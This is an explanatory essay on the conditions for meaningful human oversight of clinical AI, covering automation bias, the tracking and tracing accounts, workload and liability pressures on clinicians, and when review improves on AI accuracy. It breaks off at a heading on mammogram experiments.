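# Social conditions for meaningful human control over clinical AI

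## What it means for a clinician to control an AI system

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or similar automated inference to inform, draft or carry out decisions about patient care. To keep it safe, hospitals, insurers and regulators often rely on a doctor, nurse or other clinician to review the software's output and decide whether it should affect the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such a review (BMJ, 2026). In an American Medical Association study cited in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), two thirds of health care professionals reported using AI in their work, and many wanted more oversight. According to the same article, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II thinks current policy already relies too heavily on the individual clinician.

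People use "control" to mean anything from signing a document to having the power to change what happens to a patient.

### Where the human check sits

Clinical AI comes in several kinds. Risk scores use a patient's record to calculate a number, such as the chance of deterioration in the next few hours. Image readers mark suspicious areas on scans or separate normal-looking scans from the rest. Language models, which learn to generate text from very large amounts of it, draft discharge letters and replies to patients' messages. Ambient scribes record consultations and draft the clinical notes. Agents, the newest kind, carry out a series of steps, such as ordering a test, reading the result and booking the follow-up appointment. Regulators treat these tools very differently. Radiology software counts as a medical device, according to BMJ, while emergency departments often run risk scores that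 their own hospital built and no regulator has examined. The generative AI used in general practice is often a general-purpose product that is also unregulated.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of European rules, describes software that reads prostate magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans for signs of cancer. The software can rule cancer out on some scans, and when it is uncertain, an expert reviews the scan manually. Staff can also override the software at any point. If the image is poor or the result does not seem right, they should send the case to a radiologist and record why. An expert therefore sees a scan that the software has confidently cleared only if somebody notices a problem.

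Manual review of the uncertain scans puts a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses "human on the loop" for arrangements in which the software acts first and staff look at its actions afterwards. *Human oversight* is the wider work of monitoring an AI system, judging its outputs and stopping or correcting it. It includes tasks that nobody can do one patient at a time, such as noticing that the software has missed more cancers since the hospital bought a new scanner. An *override* is a clinician's decision to reject or depart from an AI output.

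All of these terms are harder to apply to agents. A clinician given a risk score can simply decide what to do about it. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that a clinician overseeing an agent may also need to know what it has already done, what it will do next, and under what conditions it will stop or hand over to a person.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It can lead to what psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the software may mark a harmless shadow as a tumour, and the radiologist recommends an unnecessary biopsy. In an error of omission, the software marks nothing, and the radiologist looks less carefully than usual and misses a tumour she would have found alone. The omission is harder for her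 to catch because there is no mark on the screen for her to question.

*Under-reliance*, the opposite fault, means dismissing correct advice, and it does more harm as the software improves. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ, 2026) reports that AI systems working alone can now beat people who have access to those same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. Such tasks cover only part of clinical practice, but a clinician who often overrides the software may be making care worse. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, describes the aim as "calibrated trust", in which staff neither dismiss the software by reflex nor accept it blindly. A count of overrides is hard to interpret by itself, because a low count is equally consistent with excellent software and inattentive doctors.

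### Responsible on paper

A hospital policy can make a doctor responsible for an AI-drafted letter, but it cannot by itself give her control over the letter, because control depends on what she can find out and change. *Formal oversight* is oversight that exists on paper, such as a required signature, whether or not it can alter the outcome. Its usual record is an *attestation*, a clinician's statement that they have reviewed an AI output.

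A doctor can have an explicit right to decide and still have little control in practice. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) discusses NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Officially, the score only supports the doctor, who remains free to prescribe. But the paper draws on work by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, according to which doctors who prescribe opioids to patients with high scores expose themselves to legal risk and may lose their licence. The score can also be wrong. A long journey to the pharmacy can raise it, which counts against people in rural areas. One woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, had to leave hospital because of a high score, and it later emerged that the system had counted her pet's medication as hers.

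Doctors who defer to NarxCare look like a typical case of automation bias. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept the comparison and add that, apart from any habit, the law gives these doctors a reason to defer. A doctor might therefore follow a score they know is wrong.

### Tracking and tracing

A system is under *meaningful human control* when human reasons shape what it does and some person can properly answer for the result. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments adopted it before anyone had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the standard philosophical account.

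They begin by arguing that being in the loop is not enough for control. Someone whose whole task is to push a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence anything that matters. Even a person whose actions make a real difference may not understand what the machine can do, or may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances. The stricter forms of legal responsibility, especially criminal responsibility, normally require knowledge, capacity and opportunity, so blaming a person who had none of them is unfair and hard to uphold in court.

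Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to the literature on free will for a better standard. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone across the street who needs help but cannot make himself go out. His behaviour fails the first test because he recognises a strong reason to go, but it has no effect on what he does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same tests to a larger process that includes the machine, its interface and the people around it.

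The *tracking* condition requires that this whole arrangement respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make "respond" precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be some fact that matters, say that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and let M be the method by which the hospital establishes it. M tracks P if both of these hold:

- if P were true, M would register that P;
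- if P were false, M would not register that P.

The conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a run of correct answers does not prove that they hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but was found to be detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that works on probabilities can still meet the conditions if it is reliable enough for its purpose, and somebody has to decide how reliable is enough.

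The arrangement must respond to changes in people's reasons as well as to the facts. If a patient with advanced cancer decides that she wants comfort rather than further attempts at a cure, a system that keeps recommending aggressive treatment may have every fact about her tumour right and still fail to track her reasons.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Neither group meets both parts of the condition,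 so the system is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intended any misuse.

Suppose a language model has drafted twelve discharge letters for a hospital doctor at the end of her shift. The ward needs the beds, so she signs all twelve without opening them, and one leaves out a penicillin allergy.

Her review tracks nothing, because she would have signed the letter just the same had it been correct. The other eleven letters may still be accurate, because the software may have followed the patients' records well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also do not require a system to track the reasons of the person operating it. It can track those of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead. If the arrangement passes the tracking test, her review does not help it pass, and she will not catch the software's errors by signing.

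It is less obvious whether the doctor meets the tracing condition. She knows that her name is on the letters, and she may also know that language models leave things out. Read literally, the definition requires her to understand the system, and she might do so without having read any of this output. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say the condition is meant to ensure that there are always people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, and she was not able to. Perhaps a manager meets the condition in her place, someone who understands the software, knows that nobody reads the letters and accepts that he will answer for the results. More probably, understanding and responsibility are split, as they were between the programmers and the commanders. The developer knows how often the model drops an allergy and assumes that doctors read the drafts, while the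 doctor expects to be blamed for mistakes and thinks there will hardly be any.

It also matters why the doctor had no time. The idea of tracing comes from cases like the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. If the doctor had half an hour for the letters and spent it on something else, responsibility traces back to that choice. If she was rostered only four minutes, it traces back to whoever wrote the roster, or to the *deployer*, the organisation that put the system into use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do give operators a prior duty, using the example of airline pilots. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, and may be at fault if he skips the check and later finds that it does not. But he relies on engineers and inspectors when he makes the check, and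 designers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult. A junior doctor who joins a ward where the software is already running has much less chance to inspect it than a pilot has to inspect an aircraft.

The account allows people far from the bedside to hold control, so a clinician in the loop is neither sufficient for it nor strictly necessary. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and by the same reasoning so does a hospital that deliberately tunes a discharge tool to empty its beds too early. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio tighten the account for clinical use. They write that tracing responsibility to just any person in the chain, such as a lawmaker, is not enough, because lawmakers cannot answer for what happens between a particular doctor, a patient and an AI system. Physicians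 themselves must hold control. Patients' reasons must also reach the system, and in the NarxCare cases they often did not, because staff trusted the score more than the person in pain. A defender of the looser 2018 version could reply that a well-run hospital might do better with a safety team that understands the software than with a hundred doctors who do not. Which view a hospital adopts determines whom it has to equip.

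### How the idea has fared in health care

Health researchers quickly adopted the term "meaningful human control" but mostly left it undefined. For *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) searched five databases and an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines and found 42 health-related documents that used the term, all published between 2016 and 2021. In 28 of them, it appeared in only one or two paragraphs. They also coded 168 passages for details such as who exercises control, when, and for what purpose. Each detail was missing from between 103 and 161 of the passages. Only 8 documents mentioned tracking and tracing, though all 8 described the two conditions as central. The researchers concluded that health care had no robust concept of meaningful human control.

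When the documents named people, they usually named designers, who make control possible, and clinicians, who exercise it. Hardly any said who should check afterwards whether there had been any control. Hille and colleagues therefore propose three strands of work. *Enabling* control means putting in place what it needs, which is a job for legislators and researchers as well as designers. *Exercising* (or "enacting") control falls to clinicians, perhaps with patients. *Evaluating* control means checking whether it existed and served its purpose, then using the findings to improve the other two strands. In the case of the doctor with twelve letters, someone responsible for evaluation could have noticed months earlier that nobody on the ward was opening the drafts.

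People usually hold a clinician responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. Hille and her colleagues found the reverse idea in the documents they reviewed, that clinicians have a responsibility to make sure there is control in the first place. They think other parties presumably share this responsibility. They also warn against treating the phrase "meaningful human control" as proof that a system is appropriate, since a system can be under such control and still be wrong for a given patient. In a blog post about the review, *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023), they call misuse of the label "MHC-washing", after greenwashing.

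The search ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it does not cover how people discuss control over AI-drafted letters or ambient scribes. But the main finding has held up. In 2026, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio still describe an account of control for clinical practice as underdeveloped, and they object that the three strands do not specify when a clinician has control.

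### Four conditions

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen offer something closer to a working test in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. They argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight, and that four conditions must hold for human judgement to protect patients. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, the clinician must know the system, have enough time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able in practice to intervene. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) reports the commentary's own terms for these conditions as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

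Each condition can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the prostate software has wrongly cleared a scan, and a radiologist reviews the result at each of four imaginary hospitals.

- At one hospital she has plenty of time, may reverse the result and can hold back the letter to the patient. Nobody has told her that the software does badly on men with metal hip implants, and this man has one. She trusts the confident score on a doubtful image. She lacks *knowledge*.
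- At another she knows all about the implants, but she has sixty scans to get through before noon and gives this one a few seconds. She lacks *time*.
- At a third she sees the tumour. She is a trainee, though, and the department allows only a consultant to depart from the software's result. She lacks *authority*.
- At the last she sees the tumour, and the decision is hers. The booking system sent the man his all-clear as soon as the software had finished, and it offers no way to recall the letter or reopen the case. She lacks the *ability to intervene*.

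All four hospitals could produce the same attestation, that a radiologist reviewed the scan.

The four conditions fit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's older account fairly well. The knowledge condition matches part (a) of tracing, and the other three let the clinician's reasons affect the outcome, as tracking requires. But the older account leaves open who is in control, whereas the four conditions start from the assumption that a hospital is relying on someone's judgement and are used to assess whether that person can exercise it.

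Atiku and colleagues do not say how much of each capacity a reviewer needs, and no single amount would suit every task. They suggest comparing a reviewer's capacities with the specific output she has to check. Five minutes is plenty of time to check a three-line reply to a patient, but far too little for the summary of a six-week stay. They also distinguish authority over a single output from authority over the system. A doctor who may correct any note but cannot get anyone to act on an error that recurs every day has only the first kind.

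Some knowledge about an AI system is out of a clinician's reach. An endoscopist, who examines the gut with a camera, cannot inspect the data used to train the software, or detect without help that its accuracy has fallen as the patients changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore argues that developers and hospitals should share responsibility with the endoscopist. Patients still seem to expect a good deal from the doctor. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey that the paper cites, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary.

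The four conditions make an effective check possible but do not ensure it, since a clinician who has all four may still defer to a wrong result or reject a right one. The conditions also overlap in practice. For example, a clearer screen can shorten the time a check takes. Software design determines whether there is a button to recall a letter, while the hospital sets the workload of sixty scans before noon and the rule about consultants. Researchers disagree about whether software design or hospital decisions do more of the damage.

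## Two explanations of why oversight fails

Suppose a radiologist approves a scan that the software has wrongly cleared. On the *design-and-training account*, she probably did so because the screen misled her or she lacked the skill to judge what it showed. On the *institutional account*, she more likely did so because she had too many scans to read, disagreeing would have caused her trouble, or her department had organised the work so that her opinion came too late. Few writers hold only one of these views, but the difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to spend a limited budget on a better display and a training course or on another radiologist.

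### Misleading screens and untrained users

The design-and-training account has three premises.

1. When an output is wrong, the clinician often has evidence of the error in front of her or could easily get it.
2. She overlooks that evidence because of predictable habits of mind, which the presentation of the output can strengthen or weaken.
3. Designers can change the presentation, and teachers can show her how the software fails and how to question it.

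If all three are true, better screens and training would let her catch many errors that she now misses.

*AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) focuses on habits of mind. Doctors often decide in a hurry and without knowing the odds, conditions in which people take shortcuts such as deferring to an authority or keeping to the default. An AI estimate can be both an authority and a default. A doctor who has seen the estimate may also pay more attention to findings that agree with it. The paper cites studies in which physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate computer advice. In other studies, people were reluctant to follow an algorithm at all, so designers cannot assume that every user errs in the same direction.

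Kostick-Quenet and Gerke propose *nudges*, which change how software presents a choice but leave every option open. Suppose a program estimates a patient's chance of surviving for a year after an operation. Before relying on the estimate, the doctor would fill in a short checklist of the other clinical, psychological and social factors she has considered and the colleagues she has consulted. The checklist would prompt her to look for contrary evidence, and the hospital could learn from her answers how she uses the tool. Their evidence for nudges comes mostly from studies of online political discussion and privacy settings. They acknowledge that hardly anyone had tested such ideas in clinical trials, and they call for trials in which the software's intended users work with it. Experimenters have since tried several designs on doctors.

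Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, have some stronger designs to choose from. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI for cancer pathology, recommends that the pathologist complete her own reading before the software reveals its marks. This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes users form their own judgement or pause to reason before they accept AI advice. The review also recommends marks that she can switch on and off, a record of each override, and a calibrated probability in place of a simple yes or no. A probability is calibrated if it matches the real frequency:

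P(cancer | the software reports probability *p*) = *p*

If the software is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 slides it scores at 0.9 will contain cancer. The pathologist then knows how much to trust a score of 0.9 in general, but not which ten or so slides are the exceptions. A technologist interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) warned that neural networks can be highly confident and wrong, so a hospital that sends people only the low-confidence cases will miss those errors. A regulator in the same study pointed out that software may recognise a hundred abnormalities but be unable to recognise a normal image. A good display would therefore also list what the software cannot detect.

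Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. *The EU AI Act* recommends that hospitals use "explainability dashboards" to reduce automation bias. But Kostick-Quenet and Gerke quote an earlier article, co-written by Gerke, which calls such explanations "fool's gold" when the model is a black box. A separate algorithm generates the explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not match how the model produced its output. The doctor may wrongly think she understands the software. So in its best version, the design-and-training account is that displays should lead to better decisions when tested with real users, whether or not they explain anything.

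The case for training is that a clinician who knows where a tool tends to fail can check for errors there. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a 2026 paper on diabetes care, argues for formal teaching in how to use AI, when to trust it and when not to trust it automatically. It says training would increase trust among patients, who want more clinical oversight, and clinicians, who want protection from liability for the software's errors. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke report growing agreement that medical students should learn some data science and statistics, but they think there is too little evidence to say what guidance doctors should get. They favour building safeguards into the software, partly so that doctors do not have to work out its proper role by themselves.

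### Workload, blame and hierarchy

Defenders of the institutional account can accept most of what psychologists have found about automation bias. Their own argument has these premises.

1. Checking takes time and attention, and the clinician's employer largely decides how much of each she has.
2. Disagreeing with the software often costs her more than agreeing with it.
3. The organisations that set these conditions can leave the blame with her when a check fails, so they have little reason to improve them.

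It would follow that most failures will continue after the hospital has improved the screen and trained the staff.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and call it a "fragile assumption" that they can also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a 2026 paper on AI-written clinical notes, describes clinicians as having a finite "verification budget" and predicts that they will stop trusting a tool once checking it takes more than they have. AI can shrink that budget if managers buy a tool to save time and then schedule more patients, leaving less time for careful checks. The problem is worse where doctors are scarce. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026)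 call it unrealistic to rely on continuous human availability in many low-income and middle-income countries.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues illustrate the burden of disagreeing with an AI tool through the example of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's result, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she must document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and the endocrinologist may be liable for it.

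Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why good information may not solve her problem. Let *p* be the chance that the nodule is malignant. Count the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as 1 and the harm of a delayed cancer diagnosis as 50. If the doctor thinks only of the patient, she should override the tool whenever 50*p* < 1, which means whenever *p* is below 2%. Now add her own costs, say 0.2 for the paperwork and 30 for the legal consequences if she overrides the tool and there is a cancer. She will override only when

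50*p* + 30*p* + 0.2 < 1,

which means when *p* is below 1%. For every nodule between 1% and 2%, she orders a biopsy that the patient would be better off without, even if the screen shows her the exact value of *p*. Any cost that falls on her only when she overrides will create such a gap. Better design could still help in some cases. If the display revealed that the tool had reacted to a flaw in the image, for example, *p* might fall far enough for her to override it anyway.

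The endocrinologist has already noticed the likely error, so a course on how to spot errors would do little for her.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want to change who is responsible. They argue that current governance makes responsibility individual and hides the part that institutions play. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who contributes to the processes behind an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. They give three connected reasons why human-in-the-loop oversight fails:

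- AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale;
- harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once escape a form of oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer;
- clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

Only the last of these concerns the conditions of clinical work. Suppose a tool underrates pain in elderly migrant women. A doctor who sees two such patients a year probably will not notice, however much time she has with each. To detect the error, someone has to compare results across the whole hospital, and adding ward staff does not ensure that anyone will.

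In their viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one voice in their deliberations, that communities own the governance of these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones, and that liability move from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also concede part of the other explanation, writing that deference to algorithms reflects "cognitive as much as structural pressures".

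### The burden of constant training

The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst, who studies hospitals that use algorithms, thinks that training can make matters worse. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) draws on roundtable discussions with 121 doctors and nurses who work with algorithms and 35 ethicists and software engineers. Van Voorst argues that a few short courses cannot teach a doctor to understand computation. Because the software keeps changing, the training would also have to continue indefinitely, and staff already lack the time to give patients the best care. A professor of cardiology at a Dutch hospital told her that staff attend courses "en masse to check off the checkbox" while thinking about the next patient.

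Van Voorst expects some of the hours for training to come out of the bedside experience through which young doctors learn to sense that something is wrong with a patient. A doctor without that experience may have little impression of her own to compare with the software's answer. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a commentary based on workshops and fieldwork in hospitals, adds that continuous "digital literacy" training gives a false sense of security, because clinicians remain non-specialists in software. Both commentaries are good evidence of how clinicians experience the demand for training, but neither measured whether trained clinicians catch more errors.

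Macrae calls the organisational problem *supervisory degradation*, meaning inadequate organisational arrangements for supporting and assuring the supervision of automated systems. He interviewed 35 people involved with AI in English health care between 2019 and 2021. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters and only six were clinicians, so the findings are mainly risks that well-informed people foresaw. Interviewees wanted hospitals to provide both basic education ("how to read an x-ray; how to read an AI", as one clinician put it) and systems that let clinicians override outputs. One expert distinguished using a device from supervising a system and thought the difference might require hospitals to rethink clinical work. Macrae's study therefore treats training as something an organisation owes its staff, which would make a badly trained clinician an example of institutional failure.

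The same mixture appears in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Stefanie Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Several interviewees expected AI agents to replace routine tasks with monitoring and correcting the agents, which the researchers call "second-order workload". One nurse worried that she would never be completely finished, because the system would keep running after her shift.

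The last of the study's five themes is that meaningful human control requires organisational conditions. Participants wanted clear rules about which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and when a person must step in. They also wanted software they could understand and training in its limits. One nurse said, "Without training and involvement, this will either be rejected or blindly trusted." Participants did not separate the two explanations very sharply. Few clinicians have worked with such agents, so the interviews were mostly about expectations and cannot establish which remedy would work.

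### Objections on both sides

One objection to the institutional account is that institutions act partly through interfaces. A doctor encounters the hospital's policy on disagreement as a box to fill in on a screen. In pathology, recording each override is a safety feature because it lets the hospital audit disagreements and improve the system. In the thyroid example, however, documentation is one of the things that discourage the doctor from disagreeing. The box may be the same in both cases, but its effect probably depends on how long it takes to fill in, whether agreeing also requires a reason, and what managers do with the answers. A designer can settle the first two only if the hospital allows it.

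Critics can also object that "institutional pressure" is too broad to test. Defenders can attribute an error approved by a busy doctor to workload, and one approved by a doctor with a quiet afternoon to hierarchy or fear of blame. Unless they say in advance which pressure they expect to matter, no result could count against their explanation. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 paper on the governance of clinical AI, asks institutions to specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and scope for independent judgement, with what authority to override or reverse it, and how they document the review. Researchers could make the explanation more testable by varying any of these while holding the others fixed. The design-and-training account also needs specific predictions made in advance, since after any failure someone can say that the display was poor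 or the course too short.

The institutional account also has to explain why clinicians who work under identical conditions behave differently. Two doctors on the same shift, with the same software and the same legal risk, may make opposite decisions about the same output. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke cite evidence that people with less expertise in a subject are more likely to follow bad advice about it. Workload alone cannot explain such a difference. A defender of the institutional account could reply that employers and medical schools decide how people acquire expertise. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted care, describes a risk of "never-skilling", in which doctors who rely on AI early in their careers fail to learn basic clinical reasoning. Individuals could also differ even if institutional pressure makes all of them somewhat more likely to defer to the software.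 Still, these differences count against any version of the account that treats clinicians as interchangeable.

Fieldwork in *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. Dutch dermatologists used software that estimated the risk of skin cancer from photographs of moles. They knew from pilot studies that it rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. One dermatologist said his real work began when the software gave a high score. Van Voorst watched him zoom in on a photograph and decide to see the patient before doing anything else. In an Estonian laboratory, physicians used AI to find patterns in blood samples that might help explain rare diseases. They all said a human should oversee the system, but none of them knew how it reached its predictions. The head of the department told van Voorst that the algorithm made no mistakes,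 and nobody questioned a result in the one meeting she could attend.

The two groups differ on the knowledge condition, as one would expect from the design-and-training account. The dermatologists knew how their software failed, while the Estonians believed that theirs did not fail. But it also seems that nobody in Estonia organised a check, and staff used the results as the starting point for research and grant applications. The tasks were different too. A dermatologist can look at a mole and form an opinion, whereas no human had ever done the work of the Estonian system. Even with a clearer screen or an extra hour, the Estonian physicians would have had no independent answer to compare with the system's. They would have needed another way to test its findings, such as using a separate set of patients.

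### Oversight as a job

Some researchers take an intermediate position, treating oversight as a job that an organisation can design well or badly. They judge the screen by how it affects the worker's day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, allows people to gain mastery, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The paper combines this model with a proposal by Sterz and colleagues that an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own state (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job well. Motivation is missing from the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set out, so a clinician could meet all four and still see no point in checking.

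Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who had to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it frustrating and ineffective.

In a later and longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. The tutors remained unsure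 whether their feedback mattered, and the team used it only once during the study to update the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing connection between the overseer's corrections and the system's behaviour.

Neither study took place in a clinical setting. Faas and colleagues expect their framework to apply to diagnosis and treatment planning, but grading tests involves no patient and little personal risk for the overseer. The tutors also found their workload mostly tolerable, while many hospital doctors would not describe theirs that way. The finding about feedback seems most likely to apply to clinical work. A doctor whose corrections never stop an error from recurring has a good reason to stop reading the AI's output closely. A designer could add a button for reporting such errors, but someone at the hospital or the developer would have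 to act on the reports.

### Patients in the reasoning

Both accounts usually assume that a clinician checks the software. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on the ethics of machine-learning decision aids, argues that patients should share in the reasoning. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who interprets Kant's idea of reason as something like free citizens reaching agreement, with none having dictatorial authority. Guidelines on AI ethics tell doctors to "balance" principles such as accuracy and explainability but don't explain how. The article proposes that doctors and patients integrate these principles by working through the particular case together, as "fellow workers". The patient would help interpret the software's output, as well as stating her preferences and giving consent.

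The proposal goes further than Kostick-Quenet and Gerke's suggestion of a screen on which patients would circle the treatment goals that matter to them. That screen would collect patients' values, but patients also know facts that the software lacks. The woman whose NarxCare score included her pet's medication could probably have explained the mistake if staff had gone through the score with her. Abulibdeh and colleagues' plan to treat AI as one voice in clinical deliberation would allow such a conversation.

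Patients will be less help with other kinds of error. They usually cannot tell a cyst from a tumour on an ultrasound image, and some are too ill or frightened to question anything. Discussing an output also takes time, so a hospital that involves patients without lengthening appointments may only add a second formality, a consent box next to the doctor's signature. Patients therefore need much the same conditions as clinicians, including knowing what information the software used and having someone who will act on what they say.

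### What the two accounts predict

The accounts disagree most clearly about what would happen if a hospital changed one thing and left the rest alone.

| Change | Design-and-training account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Clinicians catch more wrong outputs, even with the same workload. | Little changes where clinicians lack time or expect trouble for disagreeing. |
| More time | The gain is small, because a longer look at a misleading screen can still mislead. | The gain is large, provided managers do not fill the time with more patients. |
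| More authority | Only errors that clinicians already recognise become easier to stop. | Overrides rise, especially among junior staff, and more errors stop before they reach patients. |
| Shared liability | Clinicians still miss the errors they cannot see. | Clinicians approve fewer outputs that they privately doubt, and hospitals begin to invest in better checks. |

Because a count of overrides alone is ambiguous, researchers who test these predictions need to measure both how often clinicians reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones. Good training should raise the first rate without raising the second, because it helps clinicians tell wrong outputs from right ones. Relief from liability might raise both, because it makes every override less risky for the clinician. It could even make some clinicians careless, if fear of blame had kept them checking.

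Researchers can also ask a doctor what she thinks before she sees the AI output, and again in private afterwards. If she believed the wrong output, a better display or more training might have helped her. If she doubted it and signed anyway, as the endocrinologist might, authority and liability are more plausible causes. If she never opened the file, the researchers should find out how much time she had. She may have had plenty of time but concluded from experience that the software was always right, which would point back to training.

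A failed remedy is harder to interpret, because the remedies may depend on one another. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, calls AI literacy "necessary but insufficient" and says that clinicians also need time, authority, routes for escalating a problem and audits. If that is right, training could fail by itself but still help when combined with the other conditions. A fairer test would compare four groups of similar wards, one with extra training, one with extra time, one with both and one with neither. If only the wards with both improved, a hospital that had tried one remedy alone would have been mistaken to abandon it, because it needed both.

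## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Researchers can test the design-and-training account by putting deliberate errors in AI advice, varying the screen design or the training, and counting how often doctors reject the wrong advice and how often they reject sound advice. Participants usually have plenty of time, can disagree freely and will not be blamed for their answers. If they still follow bad advice, workload and fear cannot fully explain why.

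### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a recorded heart sound is normal. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *s* the chance that the doctor overturns a right answer and *c* the chance that she corrects a wrong one. The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left its answer alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *s*), or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*c*. Adding these gives

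accuracy with review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone is right with probability *a*. Review beats it only if the doctor corrects more answers than she spoils:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*

With an AI that is 96% accurate, *c* must be more than 24 times *s*. Such an AI makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A doctor who corrects half of them adds 20 right answers, but she cancels that gain if she overturns 20 of the AI's 960 correct answers. At 99% accuracy, *c* must be more than 99 times *s*.

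Suppose a doctor ignores the AI and is right with probability *h*, whether the AI is right or wrong. Then *c* = *h* and *s* = 1 − *h*, and the formula gives an accuracy of *h*, so her review helps only if she is more accurate than the AI. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on it, but only if she can sense which of its answers to distrust.

The inequality counts all mistakes equally, which a hospital may not want to do. Suppose the doctor's corrections all catch heart defects that the AI missed, while the answers she spoils lead only to unnecessary referrals, and a missed defect does 12 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. At 96% accuracy, *c* then only has to be more than twice *s*.

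### Mammograms and an invented AI product

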